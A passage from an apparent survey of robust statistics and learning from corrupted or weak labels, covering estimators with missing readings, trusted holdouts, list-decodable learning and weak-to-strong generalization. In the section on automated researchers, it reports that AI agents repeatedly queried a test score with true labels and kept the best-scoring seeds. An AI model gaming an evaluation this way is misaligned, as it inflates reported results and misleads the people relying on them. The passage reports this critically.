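The simplest consistent estimator in Ma and colleagues is the average of the highest and lowest recorded levels. It works because the tails of a normal distribution fall off so steeply that losing half of the high readings lowers the highest one only slightly, and by less as the record grows. The estimator doesn't require knowing ε.

Suppose the gauge loses half of all readings above the river's mean level and none below it. As the record grows, the mean of the recorded readings settles 2.7 cm below the true mean, and the median 3.2 cm below it. The average of the highest and lowest readings has a typical error of about 2.7 cm with 1,000 readings, 1.9 cm with a million and 1.3 cm with a trillion. Most of this error is random, because those two readings vary a lot from one sample to the next.

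Ma and colleagues therefore propose a better estimator. For each possible mean, it compares the actual record with all the records that a gauge with the given ε could produce. It then picks the mean that gives the closest match in Kolmogorov distance, which is the largest difference, at any level, between the two records' shares of readings below that level. This estimator achieves the best possible rate except in an intermediate range of ε, where its squared error may be larger by a logarithmic factor.

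Both estimators depend on the levels being exactly normal, even at the extremes, where the hydrologist has the fewest readings to check this. A single 9999 left in the data would ruin the average of the extremes. If she assumes less about the levels, some error remains however much data she collects. The table gives the size of this error for ε = 0.1, ignoring constant factors, and compares it with the error under contamination that can also insert false readings.

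| What she knows about the true levels | Readings missing | False readings as well |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly normal, standard deviation 10 cm | none | 1.1 cm |
| Tails as thin as a normal distribution's | 1.1 cm | 1.6 cm |
| Only a limit on the variance | 1.1 cm | 3.3 cm |

She also needs to know how far to trust her estimate. *Adaptive confidence intervals with missing data* (Ma, Verchand and colleagues, 2026) studies how narrow a valid confidence interval for the mean can be. Suppose half of 10,000 readings are missing, and the gauge lost them regardless of the river's level. If she knows this, the width of her interval is on the order of 0.14 cm. If she doesn't know how the gauge loses readings, the width is on the order of 2.6 cm, because the interval must also allow for losses that depend on the level. If she doesn't know the river's standard deviation either, the width doesn't shrink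 to zero however many readings she collects, because a record that looks normal could be what remains of a wider distribution with a different mean.

### The computational cost in many dimensions

One can estimate the means of d quantities at once by applying the one-dimensional method in enough directions to cover the space finely, but the number of directions needed grows exponentially with d. In 2026, *High-dimensional estimation with missing data* and work by Diakonikolas and colleagues showed that a large class of faster algorithms needs far more data.

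Let k = (ln(1/(1−ε))/δ)², the exponent in the formula for the tails. With unlimited computing time, the number of examples needed grows only in proportion to d. But Diakonikolas and colleagues prove that for small δ, a statistical query algorithm needs either about d^k examples, up to constants and logarithms in the exponent, or an exponential number of queries. With d = 100, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, k is 4.4. Again ignoring constants, the slow method then needs about 45,000 examples and the fast ones need about 700 million.

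The proof uses moments, the averages of powers of the data. By dropping suitable readings, the adversary can make the first k or so moments of a normal distribution with mean δ match those of one with mean 0, so an algorithm needs higher moments to distinguish them. In d dimensions, there are about d^k moments of order k. The algorithm of Diakonikolas and colleagues uses these moments to find the few directions in which the mean is still uncertain, then searches exhaustively in only those directions. It needs roughly as many examples as the lower bound requires. Its running time is polynomial in d but includes a factor, independent of d, that grows doubly exponentially with k, so the algorithm would be hard to use at high accuracy.

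Linear regression does not have this gap. *High-dimensional estimation with missing data* considers normally distributed inputs and scatter, where the chance of losing a day's record may depend on both the rainfall and the level. Minimising a simple convex loss then gives close to the best possible accuracy in polynomial time. The error still shrinks very slowly with the length n of the record, in proportion to 1/√(ln n), but the number of examples needs to grow only in proportion to the number of inputs.

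The tail-based methods also fail if the gauge stops working above a certain level, because then the data have no upper tail. *High-dimensional estimation with missing data* contrasts these methods with work on truncated data, which relies on the bulk of the distribution instead. If the upper tail of a normal distribution is missing, the hydrologist can still estimate the mean from the shape of the rest, as long as she knows where the cutoff is or can assume that the missing region has a simple form.

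For a record with both missing and false readings, Chérief-Abdellatif and Näf propose in *Parametric MMD Estimation with Missing Values* (2025) choosing the model whose distribution is closest to the record in maximum mean discrepancy. This distance compares averages of a bounded measure of similarity between data points, so a single false reading of 9999 can change it only slightly. Their error bound has one term for false readings and another for readings whose chance of going missing depends on the water level. The bound does not shrink to zero as the record grows, but it holds for many kinds of model and doesn't require the hydrologist to describe how the gauge loses readings.

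## How much does a small set of trusted data restore?

Most guarantees so far depend on an assumption about the gauge that the hydrologist can't confirm from the record. She can drop some of these assumptions if she buys a few readings she has good reason to trust, for instance by sending a surveyor to the river on randomly chosen days. Such readings are expensive, so she will have far fewer than she has gauge readings. She can use them to check a finished model, choose among candidate models, or decide how much weight to give each of several doubtful records.

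### Checking a finished model

Suppose that losses lie between 0 and 1 and that the surveyor's readings were not used to fit the model. By Hoeffding's inequality, the chance that the model's average loss on n of these readings falls more than t below its clean loss is at most exp(−2nt²). This bound equals 5% when n = ln(20)/(2t²), which is about 3,750 readings for t = 0.02. If the model's average loss on them is 0.06, its clean loss is at most 0.08 with 95% confidence. This guarantee holds even if an adversary wrote all of the training data.

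| Margin t | Trusted readings for one model | Trusted readings to test 100 models and pick any of them |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 600 | 1,500 |
| 0.02 | 3,750 | 9,500 |
| 0.01 | 15,000 | 38,000 |

The last column applies only if all 100 models were finished before the test. If the hydrologist keeps adjusting a model in response to its test results, the later versions depend on the test data, so neither column applies.

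The holdout may also be corrupt. Suppose 5% of the surveyor's readings are false. A perfect flood forecast then appears wrong on 5% of the test days if every false reading contradicts it. A forecast that is wrong on 5.3% of days also appears wrong on 5% of them if every false reading agrees with it. Test results cannot distinguish these two forecasts, so no estimate of the clean loss can have a guaranteed error below 0.026. Chaudhuri, Li and Courtade (2025), in *Robust Estimation Under Heterogeneous Corruption Rates*, prove a more general result. When each of n examples is corrupt with probability ε, the best guaranteed squared error for the mean of a bounded quantity, such as a loss, is of order 1/n + ε². At ε = 5%, the two terms are equal when n = 400, so testing on many more readings than that hardly helps.

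A small trusted sample is more useful when it is used to measure the distortion. *Noisy but Valid* (2026) does this for tests of language models in which a second model judges the answers. A small labelled holdout shows how often the judge accepts right answers and how often it accepts wrong ones. The method then corrects the judge's verdicts on a much larger set, using a statistical test with a controlled false-positive rate. If the judge accepts 90% of right answers, 20% of wrong ones and 76% of all answers, the share of right answers is (0.76 − 0.20)/(0.90 − 0.20) = 80%. If the judge really accepts only 88% of right answers, the share is 82%, so the small holdout still limits the accuracy of the result.

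### A holdout from the corrupted record

The hydrologist might avoid paying the surveyor by holding out part of the gauge record. This holdout measures only observed loss, and under nasty noise she may not even be able to use it to reject the worst models, because the models and the holdout are not independent.

In an example adapted from Blanc and colleagues, the river either always floods or never does, and a learning method can easily determine which. But in 10% of its runs, the method searches for an entry that contains a list of days and returns a model that is right only on those days. The adversary replaces some entries with one that lists every day in the record, including the held-out days. There are a hundred times as many possible days as recorded ones, so each defective model is wrong on at least 99% of days but makes no errors on the held-out days.

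The sound models and the defective ones are all perfect on the holdout. If the hydrologist trains many models and breaks the tie at random, she picks a defective one about 10% of the time, however large the holdout is. Checking labels would not help her, because every label in the record is correct, even on the inserted entries. A single reading from the surveyor, taken on a new day chosen at random, would expose a defective model with probability at least 99%.

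When there is no trusted data, Blanc and colleagues shuffle the record, split it into parts, and train one model on each part. They keep all the models and pick one at random for every forecast. The error is then reliably close to the method's average, here about 10%, instead of usually zero and occasionally 99%. Staying within γ of the average with probability 1−δ takes about ln(1/δ)/γ² parts, or 1,200 for γ = 0.05 and δ = 5%, ignoring constants.

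### Choosing from a short list

Trusted data matter most when the majority of the record is false. Suppose half the readings scatter around 120 cm and half around 150 cm, and one group comes from a broken logger. The record doesn't show which group is genuine, so any single estimate is at least 15 cm off in one of the two cases. But the hydrologist can report both values and be sure one is nearly right. If the standard deviation is 10 cm, choosing the value nearer to a single trusted reading gives the right one 93% of the time. Using the average of four trusted readings raises that to 99.9%.

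*Learning from Untrusted Data* (Charikar, Steinhardt and Valiant, 2017) turns this into a general theory. It assumes that some fraction of the examples is clean and makes no assumption about the rest. In list-decodable learning, the method returns a short list of answers, at least one of which must be accurate. In semi-verified learning, the method then uses a few trusted examples to choose an answer from the list.

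The argument that a short list is enough resembles the one for resilience. Suppose that any subset containing a share α/2 of the clean examples has a mean within ρ of the mean of all the clean examples. If there are 10,000 readings and α = 20% of them are clean, then any 200 of the 2,000 clean readings must have a mean within ρ of the mean of all 2,000.

1. Search the record for groups of at least 2,000 readings that have this property, and put each on a list if it shares at most 200 readings with every group already there. Stop when no more groups qualify.
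2. The list stays short, because large groups with little overlap soon use up the record. It contains at most 2/α groups, or ten in this case.
3. The clean readings themselves form such a group. Either they are on the list or they share at least 200 readings with a group that is.
4. The mean of the shared readings is within ρ of both groups' means, so the listed group's mean is within 2ρ of the true one.

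This search takes exponential time. The efficient algorithm of Charikar and colleagues gives every example its own parameters, penalises the spread of these parameters, and reduces the weight of examples that are hard to fit under this penalty. If the clean data have a standard deviation of at most σ in every direction, and there are at least d/α examples in d dimensions, the algorithm returns a list of order 1/α candidate means, one of which is within order σ√(ln(2/α)/α) of the true mean.

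For σ = 10 cm, and ignoring constants, this error is 17 cm when half the data are clean, 34 cm at 20% and 86 cm at 5%. These errors are large for a single river level, but they do not grow with the number of measurements per day. With 10,000 measurements per day, a typical clean example lies 10 m from the mean, so a 34 cm error is far better than using one trusted example on its own. The theory is less useful for classification, because with the logistic loss the general bound is no better than the loss from forecasting 50% every day.

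Selecting from m candidates takes a number of trusted examples proportional to ln(m). By Hoeffding's inequality, about 1,200 are enough to find a model whose loss is within 0.10 of the best of ten, with 95% confidence, and about 2,100 are enough for a list of 1,000. Conversely, a method that learns from a few trusted examples can be used to produce a list of candidates. If three trusted examples would be enough to learn from, and the clean fraction α is 20%, one can draw several hundred random triples from the record and learn a candidate from each. About one triple in 125 is entirely clean, so the list probably contains a good candidate.

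Longer lists can also improve accuracy. Chen, Compton and colleagues (2025), in *High-Accuracy List-Decodable Mean Estimation*, consider normal data with a standard deviation of 1 in every direction. Earlier efficient methods had errors of at least order √ln(1/α), and no list of moderate length can do better. Reducing the error to s requires a list of about exp(ln²(1/α)/s²) entries, up to a constant in the exponent, and that length is enough in any number of dimensions. Choosing from the list then requires a number of trusted examples of order ln²(1/α)/s⁴.

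The table shows both numbers for α = 25%, again ignoring constants, and compares them with the d/s² examples needed to estimate the mean from trusted data alone.

| Error s | Length of the list | Trusted examples to choose from it | Trusted examples without the untrusted data, d = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 2 | 1,000 |
| 0.5 | 2,200 | 31 | 4,000 |
| 0.1 | 10⁸³ | 19,000 | 100,000 |

The algorithm saves a lot of trusted data but needs an enormous amount of untrusted data. Its sample size grows exponentially with the length of the list, so even the second row would require at least 10^900 readings. The result shows what a few trusted examples could achieve in principle, but the algorithm is not yet practical.

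For classification, a learner can sometimes give a single answer even when most of the data are false. *The Power of Iterative Filtering for Supervised Learning with (Heavy) Contamination* (Klivans, Stavropoulos and colleagues, 2025) considers an adversary who adds examples until the dataset is Q times as large as its clean part. The paper's classifier has an error on clean data of at most Q times the lowest error that any rule in the class achieves on the whole dataset, plus a small term. If three quarters of the dataset is false, Q is 4. If the best rule then contradicts 5% of the dataset, the error on clean data is at most about 20%. This is the earlier inequality for Huber contamination at ε = 75%.

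The bound from Klivans and colleagues does not contradict the impossibility of a single answer. If half the records for the same weather are labeled "flood" and half "no flood", the best rule contradicts 50% of them, and the bound rises to 100%. Klivans and colleagues also show that no method can guarantee less than half their bound for any nontrivial class. Their method reaches the bound without a slow search through all the rules. It works for classes that low-degree polynomials can approximate closely from above and below, and it requires knowing the true distribution of the inputs. Knowing that distribution also lowered the minimum error under nasty noise.

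### Weighting several sources

The hydrologist may have records from many gauges without knowing which are good. Konstantinov and Lampert (2019), in *Robust Learning from Untrusted Sources*, use a small trusted set to decide how much weight to give each source. They define a source's discrepancy Dᵢ as the largest difference, over all models in the class, between a model's risk on that source and its clean loss. A source with a small discrepancy may still differ greatly from the clean data, as long as every model in the class has a similar loss on both.

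Let source i have mᵢ examples and weight wᵢ, where the weights add up to 1, and let f̂ be the model with the lowest weighted training loss. If losses lie between 0 and B, then with probability at least 1−δ,

L_P(f̂) ≤ L_P(f*) + 2Σwᵢ·Dᵢ + 4Σwᵢ·Rᵢ + 6B·√(ln(4/δ)/2)·√(Σwᵢ²/mᵢ),

where f* is the best model in the class and Rᵢ measures how easily the class fits random noise in a sample of size mᵢ. The discrepancy term favours sources that resemble the truth, and the last term favours large samples.

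Suppose she has 100 trusted days and a neighbour's record of 10,000 days, with B = 1 and δ = 5%. Ignoring the Rᵢ, the bound adds 0.89 to the lowest clean loss if she uses only the trusted days. If she uses only the neighbour's record and its discrepancy is 0.05, the bound adds 0.10 + 0.09 = 0.19. At a discrepancy of 0.5 it adds 1.09, so the trusted days give the lower bound. Since no loss exceeds 1, a bound this loose is more useful for comparing weights than for certifying a model.

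The algorithm estimates each discrepancy by comparing the source with the trusted set. For yes-or-no labels, it flips the labels in one of the two datasets and trains a single model on both. The better this model does, the more the datasets disagree. The algorithm then chooses weights that keep both the discrepancy term and the last term small. The theorem assumes weights fixed in advance and uses the true discrepancies, so it does not directly cover weights chosen from these estimates.

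Konstantinov and Lampert tested the weighted method by classifying reviews of 957 Amazon products as positive or negative. For each product, they treated 100 of its reviews as trusted and 100 from every other product as untrusted. The weighted method misclassified 28.9% of test reviews, compared with 30.1% for training on the trusted reviews alone and 31.2% for training on all reviews merged. Methods that trained one model per product and combined them by a median misclassified 32.5–32.9%.

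The gains were clearer in a second experiment, on images of animals. Models learned to recognise attributes such as "black" from 59 untrusted sources and one trusted set, each with 500 images. The researchers corrupted some of the sources in one of six ways, for example by shuffling labels or blurring images. With 50 of the 59 sources corrupt, the weighted method clearly beat training on the trusted set alone in 442 of 510 combinations of attribute and corruption, and tied in the rest. It beat the best-known kind of defence, a median over sources, in at least 502, because it can use the trusted set to identify good sources even when they are a minority, while a median needs them to be a majority. With all 59 corrupt, the method did as well as training on the trusted set alone.

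Sometimes it is best to ignore the doubtful data. Chaudhuri and colleagues study data in which each example has its own known probability of being corrupt. For the mean of a bounded quantity, they show that one can discard every example whose probability is above a chosen cutoff and still achieve the best possible accuracy up to a constant factor. Suppose the gauge record has 10,000 readings, 5% of them corrupt. With 100 surveyor's readings, the squared error is of order 0.01 if the hydrologist uses only those and 0.0026 if she uses the gauge readings too. With 1,000 surveyor's readings, the error is of order 0.001 without the gauge, and adding the gauge readings no longer helps. The break-even point is about 1/ε² trusted readings, or 400 here.

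Applying this rule requires at least a rough upper bound on each corruption rate. For regression with d inputs, Chaudhuri and colleagues know the best achievable squared error only to within a factor of √d. They suspect that weighting examples individually could make better use of the dirtier ones.

### What makes data trustworthy

All these results assume that the trusted examples are independent draws from P, which is a hard condition to meet. If the surveyor calibrates her measuring rod against the gauge in case B, her readings will have the same 2 cm error, so she can't use them to detect it.

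Correct readings can also mislead. If the surveyor stays home during floods, which occur on 10% of days, her readings understate the error of a model that does badly in floods, as the gauge's readings do in case C.

The sample must also be large enough to measure the rarest error that matters. To bound the loss during floods to within 0.02, the hydrologist needs about 3,750 flood days. If she picks days at random, she needs 37,500 daily readings, which would take more than a century. She needs far fewer if she deliberately sends the surveyor out during floods, as long as she analyses those readings separately. When failures should almost never happen, n trusted tests without one imply a failure rate below about 3/n with 95% confidence. To rule out a failure rate of one in 10,000, she therefore needs about 30,000 consecutive tests without a failure.

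Test labels deserve the same scrutiny, since they often come from the same kind of source as the training labels. Konstantinov and Lampert mention incompetent and malicious workers as a typical problem with crowdsourced labels. If 3% of the test labels are wrong, a perfect model appears to have a 3% error rate, while a model that has learned to repeat the labellers' mistakes appears to have none. The test ranks the two models in the wrong order, as held-out gauge readings do in case B.

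An expert who rechecks a random sample of labels can find mistakes that the model shares with the labellers. Rechecking only the labels that the model contradicts misses these mistakes. If the expert rechecks 300 randomly chosen labels and finds no mistakes, the share of wrong labels is below 1% with 95% confidence.

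## Can a model be more accurate than the flawed labels it learned from?

Suppose the hydrologist has no trusted readings, so she trains a better model on labels from an old, crude forecasting model. Researchers call the old model the teacher and the new one the student. Even when the teacher's mistakes are systematic, the student is often more accurate, because something keeps it from copying every mistake.

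### Experiments with weak teachers

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, wanted to know whether people could supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. At OpenAI, they let a small language model play the part of the human supervisor:

1. They trained a small model on true labels and had it label new examples.
2. They trained a large model on those labels.
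3. They trained another copy of the large model on true labels, to see what it could achieve at best.

They measured success by the performance gap recovered (PGR), which is (student − teacher)/(ceiling − teacher), where the ceiling is the accuracy from step 3. If the teacher's accuracy is 60%, the student's is 75% and the ceiling is 90%, the PGR is 50%.

| Task | PGR with ordinary training |
|---|---|
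| 22 text-classification datasets | above 20% even with very weak teachers, often above 50% for the largest students |
| Chess puzzles | near zero with the weakest teachers, sometimes above 40% when teacher and student were close in size |
| Predicting which chatbot answer people prefer | about 10%, almost never above 20% |

The last task is the closest to how developers train chatbots, and it had the worst results. On the text datasets, adding a loss term that rewards the student for confident predictions, even when they contradict the teacher, raised the median PGR from about 25% to nearly 80% when the weakest teacher supervised the strongest student. In a follow-up by the research group EleutherAI, a loss of this kind was the only modification that showed possible signs of consistent improvement.

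AI agents have since achieved the highest recovery. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues used a teacher with 0.5 billion parameters and a student with 4 billion to predict which chat answers people prefer. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning earlier methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. Nine agents based on Claude Opus 4.6 reached 0.97 in five days, for about $18,000. Their best method also worked on mathematics and code, but another worked only on mathematics. One of the top methods gained 0.5 points when the researchers tried it on a production-scale model, which was within the noise.

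The agents could submit predictions as often as they liked and saw the PGR each time. Calculating that score requires true labels, which someone with only a weak teacher doesn't have. Repeated feedback from a test set also weakens the guarantee that the test set provides, and some agents tried many random seeds and kept the ones that scored best. The score of 0.97 therefore shows that a good method exists for this dataset, but not that anyone could have recognised it without true labels.

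### The misfit theorem

Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, prove a guarantee for squared loss. Let g be the true response, w the teacher and s the student, and let d(f, h) = E[(f(x) − h(x))²] be the average squared distance between two models. The student is the model in its class that lies closest to the teacher. The remaining distance d(s, w) is called the misfit. If the class is convex, meaning that it contains every weighted average of its members, and if it contains g, then

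d(s, g) ≤ d(w, g) − d(s, w).

If the teacher's error is 0.30 and the misfit is 0.10, the student's error is at most 0.20. The proof has three steps:

1. For any t between 0 and 1, the model s + t(g − s) is a weighted average of s and g, so it belongs to the class. It can't be closer to the teacher than s is.
2. Its distance from the teacher is d(s, w) + 2t·E[(g − s)(s − w)] + t²·d(s, g). Since this is at least d(s, w), we can subtract d(s, w), divide by t and let t shrink to zero, which gives E[(g − s)(s − w)] ≥ 0.
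3. Writing g − w as (g − s) + (s − w) and squaring gives d(w, g) = d(s, g) + d(s, w) + 2E[(g − s)(s − w)]. The last term is not negative, so d(w, g) is at least d(s, g) + d(s, w).

Geometrically, the teacher, the student and the truth form a triangle whose angle at the student is at least 90 degrees. The squared distance from the teacher to the truth is therefore at least the squared distance from the teacher to the student plus the squared distance from the student to the truth. If the class consists of all linear functions of some inputs, the angle is exactly 90 degrees and the student's error in the example is exactly 0.20. This explains why Charikar and colleagues found that the gain almost equaled the misfit in experiments with linear classes.

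The hydrologist can compute the misfit without true labels, and it gives her a lower bound on how much the student has improved on the teacher. To know how accurate the student is, she also needs the teacher's error, which she can measure only with trusted data.

### Which mistakes the student copies

Suppose a river rises 3 cm for every millimetre of rain, and either 10 or 30 mm falls each day, equally often. The student can be any line through the origin. The table compares three teachers, each with an average squared error of 4 cm².

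| Teacher's mistake | Misfit (cm²) | Student's error (cm²) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 cm too high in west wind and 2 cm too low in east wind, equally often and regardless of rain | 4 | 0 |
| 2 cm too high every day | 0.8 | 3.2 |
| 3.09 cm per millimetre instead of 3 | 0 | 4 |

The first mistake disappears because the student's forecasts can't depend on the wind. The student keeps most of the second mistake, because a slightly steeper line through the origin comes close to being 2 cm too high every day, though no such line does so exactly. It copies the third mistake exactly. If the class also contained lines with an intercept, the student would copy the second mistake, the constant offset, exactly too, as ERM does in case B.

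The third case is the two-worlds argument again, since the same labels would be correct for a river that rises 3.09 cm per millimetre.

The 2026 paper *Accuracy Is Not Value: Choosing Weak Supervisors by What the Student Inherits* addresses the choice that the table illustrates. A less accurate teacher can be the better one if it makes the kind of mistakes the student can't represent.

### When the theorem's conditions fail

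Without convexity, the student can be worse than the teacher. Suppose the true level is 120 cm, the teacher predicts 126 cm, and the student can predict only 120 or 130 cm. The student chooses 130 because it is closer to 126. The teacher's squared error is 36 and the misfit is 16, so the formula would give an error of at most 20, but the student's actual squared error is 100.

The theorem requires a convex class of models, so it applies when only the last, linear layer of a neural network is trained, but generally not when all the layers are. Charikar and colleagues tried three non-convex classes in simulations and found that the gain still matched the misfit, so the failure in the example may be uncommon in practice.

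If the truth lies outside the class, a large misfit may reflect the student's limitations instead of the teacher's mistakes. Suppose the true level is again 120 cm, the teacher predicts 121, and the student can't predict more than 118. The teacher's squared error is 1 and the misfit is 9, so the formula gives the student a squared error of −8, which is impossible. The student's actual squared error is 4.

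A second theorem by Charikar and colleagues allows for this by adding a term of order √ε to the bound, where ε here is the squared distance between the truth and the best model in the class. It also adds sampling terms that shrink like n^(−1/4), where n is the number of examples. Ignoring constants, ε = 0.01 adds 0.1 to the bound, and so does n = 10,000. Either would cancel the guaranteed gain in the example with a misfit of 0.10.

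These terms matter on real data. In one test of predicting molecular properties, the teacher's error minus the misfit was −0.89, while the student's error was 1.39. Even so, choosing the student with the smallest value of teacher error minus misfit gave the most accurate of eight students on two of three molecular datasets.

### The same result for probabilities

Mulgund and Pabbaraju (2025), in *Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss*, extend the theorem to Bregman divergences, a family of loss functions that includes squared error and the KL divergence. All Bregman divergences obey a version of the Pythagorean inequality used above. For log loss, the student's loss is at most the teacher's loss minus the misfit, provided training minimises KL(student‖teacher). Ordinary training on a teacher's probabilities minimises KL(teacher‖student) instead.

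Suppose the chance of a flood is 50% every day, but the teacher's forecast is 20% on half of the days and 90% on the others. The student must give the same forecast every day. Minimising KL(student‖teacher) gives a forecast of 60%. The teacher's excess log loss is 0.367 and the misfit, which is the average KL(student‖teacher), is 0.347. The student's excess loss is the difference, 0.020. Ordinary training would give 55%, which is closer to the true 50%, but the theorem doesn't cover it.

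Convexity is harder to ensure for probabilities, because the average of two logistic models is generally not a logistic model. Mulgund and Pabbaraju therefore use a weighted average of k logistic models as the student. With c possible labels, this adds an error of order √(c/k) to the bound. Ignoring constants, the added error at k = 100 is about 0.14 for two labels and 3.2 for a thousand.

They tested the method on four text datasets, with the small language model GPT-2 as the teacher and three larger versions as students. Every student had a lower test loss than its teacher, and larger students had larger misfits and lower losses. But the gain was smaller than the misfit, contrary to the formula. One important reason was that no student could represent the truth exactly. When they measured losses against the best student trained on true labels, the gain and the misfit agreed better. The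 theorem guarantees a lower loss but not a higher accuracy.

### Students that could copy but don't

A large neural network can often represent its teacher's mistakes, so its model class alone doesn't explain why it corrects them. Burns and colleagues expect that with unlimited data, ordinary training would produce a perfect imitation of the teacher and a PGR of zero. Consistent with this, when the gap between teacher and student was large in their experiments, the student's true accuracy often rose and then fell during the first pass through the training data. Stopping at peak accuracy would have added about 15 percentage points to the PGR on text datasets, but identifying the peak requires true labels.

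Larger students copied fewer of the teacher's mistakes than smaller ones, even though they had more capacity to copy them. Burns and colleagues suggest that one model's mistakes may be hard for another to fit from limited data. They also warn that this may not hold for human supervisors, because future models will probably represent human behaviour well enough to imitate human mistakes easily.

A later theoretical paper, *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026), shows how limited training can help even when the student has the same capacity as its teacher. Both are linear models fitted without any penalty on large coefficients. When the student is trained on m labelled examples, its solution lies in a space of only m dimensions, so it may be unable to reproduce all of the teacher's errors. With enough examples, the student can recover every coefficient of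 the teacher, and this advantage disappears.

*Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory* (Oliveira and Paquette, 2026) reports a much larger gain in networks where training adjusts only the last layer and the other weights stay random. Under certain assumptions about the target, the student's error is proportional to the square of the teacher's. Ignoring constants, a teacher error of 0.01 would give a student error of 0.0001. With other targets or stopping times, the gain is smaller or absent.

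Neither mechanism removes every systematic error. In the linear models of *What Makes a Strong Model?* (2026), the student can filter out much of the teacher's random error, but whatever the teacher cannot represent limits how well the student can perform. *Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization* (2025) proves that, in its framework, training on biased weak labels doesn't converge to the true function. Adding data with a different bias generally doesn't fix this.

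*From Linear to Nonlinear* (2025) argues that much of this theory, including the work on misfit, describes ideal students but usually doesn't show that gradient-based training would find them.

### Correct neighbours

A second explanation applies directly to classification. Suppose the river floods on 100 days with similar weather, and the teacher labels 90 of them "flood" and 10 "no flood". A student that has to give similar days the same label will disagree with the teacher on either 10 days or 90. Training minimizes disagreement, so the student forecasts a flood on all 100 days, which corrects the teacher's 10 mistakes.

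Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan (2024), in *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, turn this into a bound. They consider examples with the same true label, of which the teacher mislabels a share α, below one half. Two conditions matter:

- **Expansion.** Wrongly labelled examples must have enough correctly labelled neighbours. More precisely, any large enough relevant set that makes up a share u of the correctly labelled examples must have neighbours among more than a share c·u of the wrongly labelled ones.
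- **Robustness.** The student must give most examples the same label as their neighbours. Let r be the share of examples for which it doesn't.

If the student also doesn't contradict the teacher too often, its true error is at most

(its disagreement with the teacher) + α(1 − 1.5c) + 2αr/(1 − 2α).

With α = 10%, c = 0.8, r = 0 and a disagreement of 10%, the error is at most 8%. Without the two conditions, it could be 20%, because the student could be wrong everywhere it disagrees with the teacher. If the student agreed with the teacher everywhere, the bound would be −2%. An error rate can't be negative, so no student that treats all neighbours alike could copy this teacher exactly.

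Robustness is a continuity assumption on the model's forecasts, not on its loss. It requires that a small change in the input usually leaves the forecast unchanged. Lang and colleagues also prove a version that allows some neighbours of every example to get a different label, as long as most get the same one. That version needs a stronger form of expansion, one that doesn't depend on a few unusual connections between examples.

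The researchers tested the theory on film reviews. The teacher labelled a review positive if "incredible" occurred more often than "horrible", negative if the reverse was true, and left the rest unlabelled. A student that only counts words can copy this rule exactly by ignoring all other words, and then it corrects none of the teacher's errors. The researchers instead trained a linear classifier on a pretrained language model's numerical representations of the reviews. They treated paraphrases as neighbours.

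| Reviews that the teacher labelled | Measured expansion c | Teacher's error | Bound on the student's error | Student's error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truly negative | 0.85 | 11% | 5% | 4% |
| Truly positive | 0.50 | 33% | 37% | 35% |

The bounds come from a tighter version of the formula, and the student's errors are the worst of five training runs. The student corrected most of the teacher's mistakes on negative reviews but made no net improvement on positive ones. On reviews the teacher hadn't labelled, it was wrong on 16% of the negative and 29% of the positive reviews, much better than guessing.

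Systematic mistakes violate the expansion condition when they fill a whole neighbourhood. Suppose the teacher never recognises floods caused by melting snow. The days most similar to a snowmelt flood are other snowmelt floods, which also have the wrong label. A student that treats similar days alike will learn this mistake and extend it to unlabelled snowmelt floods. If the teacher instead recognises 40% of these floods, the student may do worse than the teacher, because most labels in the neighbourhood are wrong.

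The hydrologist can't find such a neighbourhood from the labels alone. Lang and colleagues show how to estimate expansion from a finite sample, but their estimate requires the true labels. Finding the set with the worst expansion is also computationally intractable, so they used a heuristic search.

Later work tries to avoid specific kinds of shared mistakes. *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?* (2025) considers cases where a misleading pattern, such as a link between a diagnosis and the way a scan was made, affects both the teacher and the unlabelled data. It proposes retraining the student on the examples it is most confident about. *Trust Functions* (2026) also aims to use weak labels selectively, by learning when to trust the teacher. It notes that confidently wrong labels can completely destabilise a student when the data change.

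### Learning from the difference between two weak answers

If two teachers share a mistake, comparing their answers may cancel it, just as a constant offset cancels when the hydrologist subtracts one gauge reading from another. Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) apply a similar idea to language models in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*. They take two weak answers to the same question, one usually better than the other, and train a stronger model to prefer the better one. They use direct preference optimisation (DPO), which raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to that of the rejected one.

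In the main experiment, they started with an 8-billion-parameter version of Tülu 3, an openly published language model, that had not yet gone through preference training. They assumed the larger of two models had written the better answer. Tülu 3's own preference data instead used answers from models with up to 72 billion parameters and quality scores from GPT-4o.

| Preference data | Average score on 11 benchmarks |
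|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 57.2 |
| Qwen 2.5, 1.5 billion parameters over 0.5 billion | 59.3 |
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion over 1 billion | 61.1 |
| Qwen 2.5, 3 billion over 1.5 billion | 63.4 |
| Tülu 3's own data | 63.0 |

The two Qwen models behind the best result scored only 57.5 and 45.8 themselves. In a separate test, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model initially averaged 63.9 across eight benchmarks. Training it to imitate the better of the weak answers lowered its average to 56.1, while training it instead to prefer those answers over worse ones raised the average to 64.5.

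Geng and colleagues prove that this can work for halfspaces with normally distributed inputs. Each model is then a direction in space, and its accuracy depends only on the angle between its direction and the true one. Let a₀, a₁ and a₂ be the cosines of this angle for the student, the better teacher and the worse teacher. Training moves the student towards the better teacher and away from the worse one. It improves the student at first if

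(a₁ − a₂)(1 − a₀²) > a₀·S,

where S measures how far this movement adds to the student's existing error. If the student is 80% accurate and the teachers 70% and 60%, the left side is 0.096. The right side depends on the kind of mistakes the teachers make:

- If their errors are unrelated to the student's, S is close to zero and the student improves. With more than 2,000 inputs, this holds for at least 90% of randomly chosen pairs of teachers with these accuracies.
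- If both have the same kind of error as the student, the worse teacher has more of it. S is then negative, so training reduces the error.
- If only the better teacher has the student's kind of error, the right side is 0.38 and training makes the student worse.

The theorem's favourable result relies on randomly chosen teachers. Models trained on similar text probably make related errors, so a real pair could fall into any of these cases.

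The comparison also gives only a direction, not how far to go. In one experiment, Geng and colleagues trained a model to prefer answers with three bold headings over answers with two, and its average rose from 5.9 headings per answer to 81.1. The experiment was meant to increase headings, but a small systematic preference for something harmless could grow in the same way.

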